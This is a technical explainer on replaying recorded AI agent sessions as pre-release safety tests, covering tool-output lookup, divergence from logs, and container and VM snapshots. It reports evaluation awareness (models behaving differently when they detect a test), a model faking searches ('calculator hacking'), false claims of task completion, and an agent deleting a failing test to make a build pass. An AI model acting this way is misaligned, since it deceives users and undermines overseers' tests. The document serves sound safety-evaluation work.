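# Rebuilding the environment of a recorded AI agent session so that it can be replayed as a safety test

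## What a recorded agent session leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like open files, run commands or fetch web pages, and chooses each next step based on the results. A trajectory is the ordered record of one session's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Before releasing a new model (the candidate model), a developer can give it the beginning of a trajectory from an earlier model's real use and watch how it continues. This is fairly easy for a plain conversation, which is almost entirely text. It is harder for an agent, because its next step acts on files, programs and remote services, most of which are missing from the record.

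Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is a fairly typical format for session records. Harbor, a framework for running agents, converts sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several other agents into this format. Each step has a number, a timestamp, a source and a message. Agent steps can also include reasoning, the name and arguments of each tool call, the output, token counts and cost. In one example from the documentation, an agent writes a file called hello.txt, and the recorded output is "File created successfully". The standard fields don't cover the other files in the folder or the programs installed on the machine, though optional extra fields could hold this information.

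Logs from real use look much the same. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, with 28.5 million tool calls. The logs include each call's arguments and result. Sessions with a log average 45.6 calls. File operations make up 39.9% of calls and shell commands 37.4%, while operations on GitHub itself, such as reading an issue or posting a comment, make up 3.8%, or between one and two per session. Shell commands can also reach the network, so the share of calls that depend on a remote machine is probably higher. The session records often lack the project's instruction file or the comment thread that started the agent, though the log sometimes contains them. These sessions are easier to rebuild than sessions run on a laptop with years of accumulated software, because each began in a fresh sandbox (an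 isolated, disposable machine).

### Why developers replay real sessions

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for OpenAI's practice of having a candidate model continue real conversations. Hand-written safety tests cover few of the situations that a released model will meet, because the test writer has to think of each failure first. Test writers also favour prompts that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the failure rate on their tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. And models often recognise that such tests are tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still rates purpose-built tests as better for rare and severe harms, which a sample of ordinary traffic may never contain.

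Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or its tendency to reason that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the ability and treats the tendency separately, since a model may be able to spot a test without considering whether it is in one.

A safety result is informative only if the model's behaviour in the test represents its behaviour after release. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this assumption silent. A model that recognises the test may behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, so the result can make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

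Evaluators already take into account how often a model says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model says it suspects a test in safety tests and in deployment traffic, and treats a high rate in the tests as a sign that the scenarios are contrived.

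The opening of a replayed session is real, which gives the model less reason to doubt its surroundings, but that can change at the next tool call. If the agent tries to open a file mentioned earlier in the conversation and the tool reports that no such file exists, the model has a reason for doubt that it would not have had in a real user's session.

### Six calls by a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a billing program's test of invoice due dates has started to fail. The agent makes six tool calls. Each call's output depends on environment state, which is everything outside the conversation that determines the output, including files, processes, remote data and the time. Some of the calls also have side effects, which are changes they make to the environment.

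| Call | What the output depends on | Reads only, or has side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the configuration file | The file on disk | Reads only |
| 2. Runs the failing test | Source files, installed packages, today's date | Minor side effects: cache and temporary files |
| 3. Looks up the date library's documentation on the web | A page on somebody else's server | Reads only |
| 4. Queries the issue tracker for the same error | A remote database, an access token, what colleagues have written | Reads only |
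| 5. Installs a newer version of the date library | The package registry, the packages already present | Side effects inside the sandbox: new packages, an altered dependency file |
| 6. Commits the dependency file and pushes it as a new branch | The local and remote repositories, an access token | Side effects outside the sandbox: colleagues see the branch, and automated builds may start |

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for these differences. A tool's author can label it as read-only or not, as destructive or only additive, as idempotent (safe to call again with the same arguments), and as open-world if it deals with outside entities. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case on all four counts. The labels are only hints, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. Their use in replay is also limited because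 they apply to a whole tool rather than to each call. A coding agent may well make calls 2, 5 and 6 through the same shell tool, so an evaluator who wants to allow the test run but block the push has to look at the command itself.

Williams and colleagues reject letting the candidate model make its calls on the real systems, because the harms that the test should forecast, such as a leak of sensitive data or a damaging change, could then happen during the test. The real systems would also often return wrong answers. By the time of the replay, someone may have closed the issue, the registry may offer a later version of the library, and the branch from call 6 will already exist.

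### One log, many possible states

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of how well language models predict what tools do, write a tool call as two functions:

s′ = T(s, a; ξ)

o = O(s, a; ξ)

Here s is the environment state before the call, a is the call with its arguments, and ξ is the runtime inputs, such as the clock. T gives the new state s′, and O gives the output o that the agent reads. Both functions are deterministic for a fixed ξ. In call 2, s includes the billing code and the installed date library, ξ includes today's date, o is a failure report of a few lines, and s′ is s plus some cache files.

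The log of a session with n calls is the sequence h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ). It omits every state s, and it includes the clock readings and random numbers ξ only to the extent that timestamps reveal them. An evaluator rebuilding the starting state can therefore require only that it be compatible with h, meaning that for some ξ, making the calls a₁ to aₙ in order from that state returns o₁ to oₙ. Many states usually meet this condition. A file that didn't affect any recorded output could have had any contents. The failure report from call 2 is consistent with several versions of the date library, and probably with several different bugs.

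As long as the candidate model repeats the recorded calls, any compatible state will do, provided the clock and the random numbers are right too. The trouble starts at a divergence, the point at which the candidate makes a call a* that the recorded session does not contain. Say the true state at that point was s and the evaluator has rebuilt ŝ. The candidate gets the right output only if

O(ŝ, a*; ξ) = O(s, a*; ξ)

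and h does not guarantee this. Suppose the candidate follows the example through calls 1 and 2 and then, where the earlier model looked up the documentation, prints the version number of the installed library. Two states that agreed on both earlier calls can now give different answers.

Liu and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a probability distribution over states given the history, Pr(S = s | h). The width of the distribution depends on what the agent's calls returned. If the agent printed a whole file, the log shows exactly what the file contained at that moment, but a test result summarizes the state of a large program in a line or two.

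Even in a small simulated environment, a session's recorded outputs may not fully determine its underlying state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed 71 recorded sessions from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as a phone, a mail client and a music service. They rebuilt each session twice, changing only how they reset the random-number generator. In four sessions, one of the rebuilt versions reproduced every printed output and the task checker's final verdict but left different rows in the phone app's database.

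A fifth session, with 65 interactions, is more informative because the two versions also agreed on the database contents. Liu and Lu then had both versions request a password reset for the same address. Both got the same reply, but the rows that the request wrote to the music and mail databases differed between versions, because the generator was at a different position in each. When they set the two generators to the same position, the difference disappeared. Either reset code could have been valid, so neither version was broken, but a candidate model that then opened the mailbox would presumably have read a different code in each version.

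Login tokens caused a second hidden difference in that session. The agent had logged in 20 times but printed only the first token, so the record didn't show that one version had issued 20 distinct tokens and the other the same token every time. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. The first token still worked in one version, but the service refused it in the other.

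### What an evaluator can copy, freeze or only imitate

Some kinds of missing state are harder to restore than others. An evaluator can copy some state by saving it and restarting from the saved version. Other state can only be frozen at the value it had during the recorded session. The evaluator has no access to the rest, so a stand-in has to imitate it.

| Kind of state | Treatment | What gets in the way |
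|---|---|---|
| Files | Copy | Somebody has to make the copy before later work overwrites them |
| Installed packages | Copy, together with the files | Reinstalling from a list of names may bring in newer versions |
| Running processes | Copy, with a tool that saves their memory | The copy must date from the same moment as the copy of the files |
| Databases | Copy if local, otherwise imitate | The owner of a remote database has to cooperate |
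| Web pages | Freeze | The log has at most the pages that the first agent opened |
| Third-party services | Imitate | Their data and rules are on other companies' machines |
| Credentials | Imitate, with dummy tokens | A real token may have expired, or may still work |
| Time | Freeze, or set the clock back | Remote machines keep their own time |
| Other people | Imitate | Nobody knows how they would have answered a different message |

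The first three rows concern the agent's own machine. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rescues agent sessions from crashes during training, and sets out which parts of the machine each kind of record covers. A trajectory log preserves the conversation but no files or processes. Git, a version-control system, preserves committed source code but not the untracked files, build products, installed packages and long-running programs that agents also leave behind. Belayer saves files and processes together, between tool calls. Its guarantee covers only the container, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run, and does not extend to agents that can write to remote services.

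*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls everything beyond that edge the outside world: remote services, payment systems, mailboxes, databases, users and organisations. Restoring a saved agent generally does not restore any of it, however complete the saved copy is. An evaluator who restores Monday's sandbox on Friday and leaves it connected to outside services gets Monday's files alongside Friday's issue tracker, a combination that never existed.

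*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, treats credentials as a separate kind of state because they give the agent its authority over outside resources. A token is easy to copy, but restoring a working one is risky. An agent that resumes from a saved point tends to word its requests slightly differently, so a live service processes each one as new and may carry out an irreversible action a second time. With a working token, call 6 would create a second branch in the real repository.

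Time takes the least work to restore of any item in the table, but it is easy to forget. The test in call 2 concerns due dates, so it may pass when replayed in a later month, and the candidate model would then be looking for a bug that has disappeared.

### Four ways to answer the next call

The simplest way to supply a tool's output is to reuse the recorded one. This is safe, and it is accurate as long as the candidate model makes the same call in the same circumstances. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, a fixed list of responses is not enough once the agent asks a different question, and the evaluator then needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the recording.

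Restoring copied state removes that limit for everything inside the sandbox, because the candidate can open any file and run any command there. Somebody must have taken the copy while the original session ran, and the restored copy must be checked to confirm that it is intact. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office and coding work, describes a replay system that rejects a restored session if its fingerprints (short codes computed from the state) do not match.

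If nobody saved a copy of the original state, an evaluator can infer it from the trajectory. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds users' files and software this way. With no original for comparison, it reruns the recorded calls and checks whether they produce the recorded outputs. As argued above, this check can expose a bad reconstruction but cannot identify the true state when several states would produce the same outputs.

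The remaining option is to imitate the tool, either with ordinary program code that keeps its own data or with a language model that writes plausible outputs. An imitation can answer calls that nobody foresaw, but its answers may be wrong. A replay of the billing session would probably use a copied sandbox for the configuration file and the test (or an inferred one if no copy exists), the recorded page for the documentation, and an imitation for the issue tracker and the push.

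## Keeping the recorded prefix and reusing recorded tool outputs

The form of replay that takes the least work restores no files or services. The evaluator keeps the first part of a recorded trajectory, the prefix, unchanged and answers the candidate model's tool calls from the log where possible. OpenAI's deployment simulation applies the first half of this method, keeping the prefix, on a large scale, and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps.

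### Deployment simulation in five steps

Each prefix is a conversation up to and including a user message drawn uniformly at random from recent conversations with a deployed model. The main experiments use about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They exclude business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results provide little evidence about agents.

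The candidate model X regenerates the next response in a conversation that a user had with an earlier model Y. Williams and colleagues write this as X → Y, so GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations is 5.4 → 5.2. They generate only one response per prefix because simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This also avoids having to make up the user's replies.

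In the audit, an automated pipeline searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For example, in "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Applied in retrospect, the audit would have found this before release. That is encouraging, but it is the only example so far, and the behaviour is fairly common.

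To estimate rates, they add any new kinds of misbehaviour to the list, choose a fixed grading prompt for each item, and count the responses that show each behaviour. For GPT-5.4 the list had 20 categories, including harassment, fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task. If K of N responses show a behaviour, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1). The added ½ keeps the forecast above zero for behaviours that never appeared in the sample.

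After release, the same graders run on real traffic from the new model. Williams and colleagues check whether the list missed an important behaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was to the observed rate. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much further off.

The sample size limits what an audit can find. For the check after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. This limit does not apply to behaviours with lower rates.

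The method is recent. In December 2025 Williams, Raymond and Carroll published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* on OpenAI's alignment blog. The post already had two of the later study's aims, avoiding evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment, and the later study uses a slightly refined version of its misalignment categories. Williams and colleagues trace the underlying question, what would have happened if a different system had faced the same past situations, to 2013 research on computational advertising.

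### From one chat response to a long agent turn

When a chat user pastes in a letter and asks for a shorter version, the prefix contains everything the candidate needs. An agent also needs tool outputs, because its "next response" runs from the user's message to the agent's final reply and may include hundreds of tool calls. The billing session in the previous section began with one user message, so a prefix that ends there contains none of the six recorded calls, and the candidate has to investigate from the beginning. Each output it reads influences its next call. For a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues therefore added a tool simulator, a language model that writes the outputs.

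An evaluator can also cut a trajectory in the middle of the agent's turn, say after call 2. The candidate then starts with two genuine tool outputs and has less left to do. But the transcript also presents another model's actions as the candidate's own, and the candidate may notice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had models continue trajectories in which the assistant had already begun to misbehave, then asked whether the earlier messages were theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 said they were not in 88% of cases. The experiment had no misbehaving trajectories that the model had written itself, so some of those answers may reflect a reluctance to admit bad behaviour.

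Results on ordinary coding trajectories were harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all of them, including most of its own successful work. One cue came from the evaluation software, which had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answer, and its attribution rates changed substantially once Wang and colleagues removed them. The recorded prefix therefore has to be unchanged in the raw text that the model receives, not just in what a person sees on screen.

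*LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) keeps a real agentic trajectory as the prefix but appends an evaluation prompt. The evaluator writes this last message, whereas in deployment simulation it comes from a real user. Evaluators can therefore test situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic, while the model still sees a long, genuine history. In the billing session, for example, the evaluator could append a message saying that the build has to pass within ten minutes, then watch whether the agent deletes the failing test.

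With an appended prompt, the test measures how often the model misbehaves when given a request that the evaluator chose, so the result can't forecast the rate in ordinary use. The model may also be able to tell where the recording ends if the new request has little to do with the preceding work or doesn't sound like the same user. Whether the environment must be rebuilt depends on the request. The model can answer a question in words without an environment, but a request to fix the build leads to tool calls on the files as they stood at the end of the recorded session.

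### Looking up a recorded output

The simplest rule for answering the candidate's tool calls is to match them to recorded outputs by position. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a tool for testing changes to an agent's code, answers the kth call to a tool with the kth output logged for that tool. It raises an error if the new run makes more or fewer calls than the recorded one, but not if it makes the same number in a different order. For example, if the recorded agent read the configuration file and then the invoice code, and the candidate reads them in the opposite order, the candidate would get each file's contents under the other file's name.

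*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes *mock* replay, which gives a new model exactly the tool results that the old model received and compares their conclusions at each step. This can show whether the new model would read the same evidence differently, but not what evidence it would have looked for or what it would have changed along the way.

To let the candidate choose its own calls, the lookup has to compare their content. It can do this in stages:

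1. **Exact match.** The tool name and arguments are identical to those of a recorded call, so the lookup returns the recorded output.
2. **Match after normalising.** The lookup first rewrites both calls in a standard form. It might sort named arguments, fill in default values, and turn relative file paths into full ones. "tests/due_dates.py" and "./tests/due_dates.py" then count as the same file.
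3. **Nearest match.** The lookup finds the most similar recorded call and decides whether its output will do. This is riskier, since requests for issue 412 and issue 421 look very similar and need different answers.
4. **Miss.** No recorded output fits, and the evaluator needs another rule.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often each outcome occurs in such a system. They recorded calls to 993 tools on 240 real servers, then used the recordings to answer a small model's tool calls during training and evaluation. An identical call gets its recorded output. For any other call, a language model looks at the most similar recordings and either reuses one, writes a new output based on them, or returns an error. Over 124,765 calls, the outcomes were as follows:

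| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, recorded output | 33.1% |
| Equivalent call (for example, a search term in the plural), recorded output | 18.4% |
| Small difference (for example, CSV instead of JSON), newly written output | 13.8% |
| Different call, error | 34.7% |

About half of the calls got a real output, and a third got an error. The results would probably be worse for a coding session, because Lu and colleagues kept only tools that need no login and keep no state between calls, and their recordings come from thousands of exploratory runs. A safety evaluator typically has one log per session, from tools that do keep state.

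### What to do on a miss

The evaluator can stop the session at the first tool call that has no matching recorded output. Every output the candidate has seen is then genuine, and the evaluator can still judge the unmatched call. For example, an attempt to push straight to the main branch is informative even if the tool returns nothing. But the evaluator can't see anything that would have happened afterward.

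Returning an error keeps the session going. Lu and colleagues defend this choice because they built each task from a recorded solution, so a call far from anything in the recordings is unlikely to be needed. Even there the rule has a drawback, since 13.8% of the calls in successful runs differed in a major way from the recorded ones. The defence doesn't hold in a safety test, where an unexpected call may be what the evaluator is looking for. The error is also false, because the real tool would have worked. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, so an evaluator who adds failures may produce some of the misbehaviour that the test is supposed to count.

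The third choice is to pass the call to a system that can produce an answer, such as a restored sandbox or a tool simulator. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, does this when exact matching fails. Even with a large set of recordings, small differences in the arguments cause some calls to miss. The system finds the eight most similar recorded calls and gives them to a tool simulator as examples. It stores the simulated outputs in a separate file so that they never mix with the real ones. Researchers can later run the missed calls on the real service and add the results, which is reasonable for looking up train times but not for calls that delete or send something.

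Chawla and Koul show why it can be worth running some calls live even when the log already contains a response. They took six recorded failures, such as an oversized refund and a deleted production file, and wrote a repaired version of each faulty tool. A test that took every response from the log failed both versions, because neither tool ever ran. When they let the tool run and reused only the first model response, the test distinguished the two versions in all six cases. Their agents are tiny and their models simulated, so this shows only that the mechanism works. They recommend a sandbox for any live tool that can do damage.

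### When the same call needs a different answer

A recorded output can be wrong for a new call even when the call matches the recorded one exactly. Suppose the candidate follows the recorded billing session through call 5, which installs a newer date library, and then runs the failing test again. This call has the same text as call 2, so the lookup returns the failure report from before the upgrade. The upgrade may well have fixed the test, but the candidate continues as if it hadn't and looks for another cause.

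In the earlier notation, the call a is the same, but the state has changed from s₂ to s₆. The log holds O(s₂, a; ξ₂), the output before the upgrade, while the correct output is O(s₆, a; ξ₆), the one after it. Any lookup that compares only the current call will return the old output instead of the correct one.

*TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the whole history. The system saves training time by reusing tool outputs across many attempts at the same task. To answer the agent's kth call, it looks for a recorded run whose first k calls match the agent's in order. If only the first part of the history matches, it restores a snapshot (a stored copy of the sandbox) taken at the end of that part and executes the remaining calls. If it has no snapshot there, it runs the whole sequence again in a new sandbox. This approach assumes that the same calls always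 lead to the same state, which is reasonable for files in a sandbox but much less reasonable for an issue tracker that other people are using.

The strict version of this rule rejects some recorded outputs that are still correct. For example, if the candidate lists a folder that the recorded agent never listed, its history no longer matches, even though the listing changed nothing. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues therefore let developers mark calls that don't change state, and skip those calls when comparing histories. An evaluator could do the same in a replay, but would have to classify shell commands one at a time. If the evaluator marks a command as harmless when it writes a file, the replay could again reuse outputs that are no longer correct.

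Remote data can change even when the agent writes nothing. Weather and stock-price tools return different outputs for the same arguments on different days, so Lu and colleagues rank recordings from the task's own run above all other recordings. Without this ranking, the model could receive a stock price from a different day than the one the correct answer depends on.

### How soon the candidate leaves the log

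Recorded tool outputs can be reused only until the agent makes a call that differs from the log. As a simple model, suppose each call matches the log with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the first n calls all match is then pⁿ, and the expected number of matches before the first mismatch is p/(1 − p).

If each call matches with probability p = 0.9, the chance of twenty consecutive matches is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and the expected number of matches before the first miss is 0.9/0.1 = 9. More than half of sessions diverge within seven calls. A session of 46 calls, about the average in the GitHub logs that Richards and colleagues collected, has less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. Raising that chance to one half would require a match rate of about 98.5% per call.

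These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is wrong in a way that matters. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured divergence on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. One model worked on a task to the end. Gonuguntla then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the container by re-executing the earlier commands, and let either a different model or the same one continue. When a different model took over at the 30% point, 74% to 77% of sessions diverged at the first action, whereas the simple calculation with p = 0.9 predicts 10%. When the same model continued, the figure was 35% for the smaller model and 6% for the larger.

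The table shows what share of the recorded actions after the cut came before the first divergence, which is roughly how much of the log remained usable.

| Original model | Cut | Different model continues | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Early | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small | Late | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large | Early | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large | Late | 39.4% | 85.8% |

A late cut helps a good deal, presumably because less of the task remains. The last column shows that a model may not repeat itself even with random sampling turned off. Gonuguntla attributes this to the serving set-up, which was noisier for the smaller model. Both models were small by current standards and solved at most 3% of the tasks. The comparison also counts any difference in a command's text as a divergence, so normalising the commands would raise the numbers somewhat.

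How much it would help depends on whether models choose different tools or just word the same calls differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks with simulated tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs of the same model had an average similarity of 0.87 in the order of tools and 0.69 in the arguments. The variation in arguments was not significantly related to task success, so much of it was probably harmless rewording that a good lookup could still match. In the same study, 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, but even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, which left little room for later ones.

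A session that diverges from the log may not rejoin it soon. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) made a web agent take a different action by removing its chosen action from the list of options. In the next three steps, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 22% to 28% of the time. After one step, the two runs were already on quite different web pages.

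### The sessions that diverge

Divergence is probably related to misbehaviour, so an evaluator who drops the diverging sessions loses more than sample size. A candidate that matches the log to the end has made the same tool calls as its predecessor. A new kind of harmful action would appear as a call that the log doesn't contain, and the evaluator would drop that session.

Dropping those sessions can badly distort the estimate. Of 1,000 sessions of 20 calls with p = 0.9, about 120 match throughout and 880 diverge. If the candidate misbehaves in 1% of the matching sessions and 5% of the others, the true rate is about 4.5%, but an evaluator who scores only complete matches will report 1%.

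The available evidence supports the same conclusion, though it concerns failed tasks rather than unsafe behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that 66.8% of calls in failed runs differed in a major way from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. The system's design causes part of that gap, because it answers such calls with errors. Yagubyan found that 90% of results were correct where a model used much the same tools every time, and 61% where it didn't.

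Gonuguntla found five cases in which continuing from the cut changed whether the task was solved. All five followed a switch of model, and none occurred in 359 continuations by the same model. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own log of the same task. The prediction agreed with the real outcome at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real outcome was a success. High overall agreement is similarly easy to get in a safety test for rare misbehaviour, because almost every run contains none.

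Most divergences will still be trivial, such as a different search term or two files read in another order, but the evaluator often can't tell from the first unmatched call whether a divergence matters. Suppose the candidate in the billing session opens a file of access tokens that the earlier model never touched. It may be checking a setting, or it may be about to use a token without permission. Its next call would show which, but that call depends on the file's contents, which the log doesn't have.

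## Copying files, containers and machines while the session runs

If somebody had saved the machine's state during the billing session, the candidate could open the file of access tokens and get its real contents. Most systems that take such snapshots do so for other purposes, such as recovering from a crash or letting an agent try several approaches from the same point. A safety evaluator also needs to restore a snapshot, but does so weeks or months later and has a different model work in it.

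### What each kind of snapshot contains

The table lists five ways to save a session's state, from the shallowest to the deepest. The times come from *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built for agents that often return to an earlier state. The CRIU times are averages over coding tasks, and the others are typical ranges.

| What the developer saves | What it misses inside the sandbox | Time to save | Time to restore |
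|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with Git | Installed packages, running programs | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| A copy-on-write file system snapshot | Running programs | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| A container image | Running programs | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Running programs, with CRIU, and a copy of the project folder | Files outside that folder | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| A virtual machine's memory, with Firecracker | The disk, which needs its own snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.1–0.7 s |

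**Code.** The developer has to save uncommitted edits and untracked files as well as the Git commit. The evaluator restores the project by checking out the commit in a fresh sandbox and copying the other files on top. In the billing session, this brings back the invoice code but probably not the installed date library. OpenAI's coding experiment restored roughly this much, using a container of code from around the time of the session. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes a feature of Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, that copies somewhat more. Inspect saves the agent's home directory, or other folders that the evaluator lists, and restores them into a fresh sandbox after running its set-up script.

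**File system.** A copy-on-write file system leaves existing data in place and writes changes to a new location. In a layered version, saving means freezing the current top layer and adding an empty one above it, and restoring means going back to an earlier stack of layers. These snapshots are small because agents change few files at a time. Dong and colleagues found that an average step in their coding tasks changed about 0.005% of the file data. The snapshots are also fast. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZFS snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds in tests that included changing 100 MB of data and creating 1,000 files.

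A container image packages the whole file system, including system libraries and installed packages, in a form that another machine can start. Docker, the most common container software, saves the container's changed files as a new layer of the image. The evaluator then starts a new container from the updated image, without the programs that were running in the old one.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves running programs by writing their processes to disk, including their memory, threads, process numbers and open files. The time this takes depends on how much memory the programs use and how many sandboxes share the machine. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 16 simultaneous 128 MB copies took 1.3 seconds, and 64 simultaneous 1 GB copies took 47 seconds.

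The files and memory have to be saved from the same moment, or a restored program may rely on files that have since changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore freezes every process in the sandbox, saves memory with CRIU and files with ZFS, and then resumes the processes. Most of this happens while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. Taking a snapshot after every tool call made system administration tasks take 1% longer, compared with 20% longer when each snapshot was a full copy.

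Firecracker runs small virtual machines, and its snapshots store the machine's entire memory, including the operating system's. When Dong and colleagues combined incremental Firecracker snapshots with disk snapshots, saving took 0.65 seconds on average and restoring took 2.6. Copying is especially slow for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. *TClone* (2026) measured one such agent that cloned its workspace as it worked. With standard virtual machines or CRIU, cloning was so slow that running the language model took less than half of the total time.

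The newest systems are much faster, but their best results don't apply to a replay months later. DeltaBox restores a session in 1.86 milliseconds on average by copying a frozen process that is still in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time to clone a chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 by letting the copies share memory. A session saved in March for a model that arrives in June has to be loaded from disk. Fast cloning becomes useful once the session is loaded, when the evaluator wants to run the candidate model fifty times from the same restored state.

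None of these methods saves the state of remote services. Planarian covers some remote changes by recording how to reverse them. For example, it stores a database's original rows before the agent changes them. Writing those rows back to the real database months later could overwrite other people's work, so an evaluator would do better to load them into a stand-in database.

### Whether running programs matter

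Saving memory takes far more resources than saving files, so it matters how often an agent depends on what is in memory. Wu and colleagues took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed and simulated one crash at a random point in each. They restored different parts of the state, then either repeated the agent's recorded actions or let the model continue live. The table shows how many tasks still succeeded.

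| What they restored | Recorded actions repeated | Model continues live |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Everything, by starting the task again | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the tasks failed when every file was restored but the running programs were not. A live model can repair some of the damage, which presumably explains the rise from 6% to 28%. But when the files were restored, the live model did worse than the recorded actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that it noticed missing state and tried to correct it, which disturbed the run further. In a safety test, the evaluator would count those corrections as the candidate's own behaviour, although the faulty restore caused them.

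These tasks depend heavily on the shell, so the loss is probably smaller in sessions that mostly edit files, but it can still affect the billing session. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a snapshot tool for terminal sessions, lists background jobs and activated environments among the state that files don't capture. An activated environment is a shell setting that selects which installed packages to use. If the restored shell has lost this setting, the test in call 2 may run with a different version of the date library, or fail because the library is missing.

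### Two routes to the middle of a session

Suppose the candidate should take over after call 5, when the agent has installed the newer library. In the earlier notation, the evaluator needs the state s₆. One route is to load a snapshot of s₆. The other is to load the starting state s₁ and run the recorded calls again:

sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, aₖ; ξₖ), for k = 1 to 5

Re-execution needs only one snapshot and the log, and it can reach any step. But it gives the right state only if the runtime inputs ξₖ, which here include server responses, match the originals closely enough. It also repeats side effects, so the evaluator has to disconnect the real repository before re-executing call 6.

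Re-execution is slower, but the delay is usually acceptable in a safety evaluation. In Dong and colleagues' tests, returning to an earlier point took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating the actions took about half of that time, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

The two routes also work well together. DeltaBox can optionally skip the snapshot after a command that only reads. To return to that point, it restores the last full snapshot and repeats the reads. In one typical trajectory, this avoided 77% of snapshots. A safety replay can often skip repeating the reads as well, because the prefix already contains their outputs. In the billing session, that would leave only calls 2 and 5 to repeat.

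### Rebuilding final states in AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges become more accurate when they can inspect an agent's environment. The benchmark has 516 trajectories labelled as successes or failures. For 333 of them, which involve files, databases or office software, Shi and colleagues re-executed the recorded actions in order in a separate environment for each trajectory. The judge then started from the rebuilt final state, where it could open a document or query a table.

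On presentation tasks, GPT-5-mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, rose from 45 to 76 when the model had tools and the rebuilt desktop. An evaluator could use the same method to find out what an agent did to a user's files, instead of relying on the transcript, which records only the agent's own account.

The method worked on tasks that Shi and colleagues had selected to suit it. They removed desktop tasks with unstable screens, such as those where a feedback window might pop up, and kept only tasks that ended in the same state each time they were run. They also excluded search tasks with fast-changing content such as prices and ratings. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but a sample of real sessions will contain many pop-up windows and changing prices.

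### What repeated re-execution discards

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a selection removes. They studied whether agents that operate a desktop can return to an earlier state after a mistake. Their test needed recorded actions that would reliably lead to the same result, so they reran each action sequence from successful trajectories three times and kept it only if the task checker accepted the result every time.

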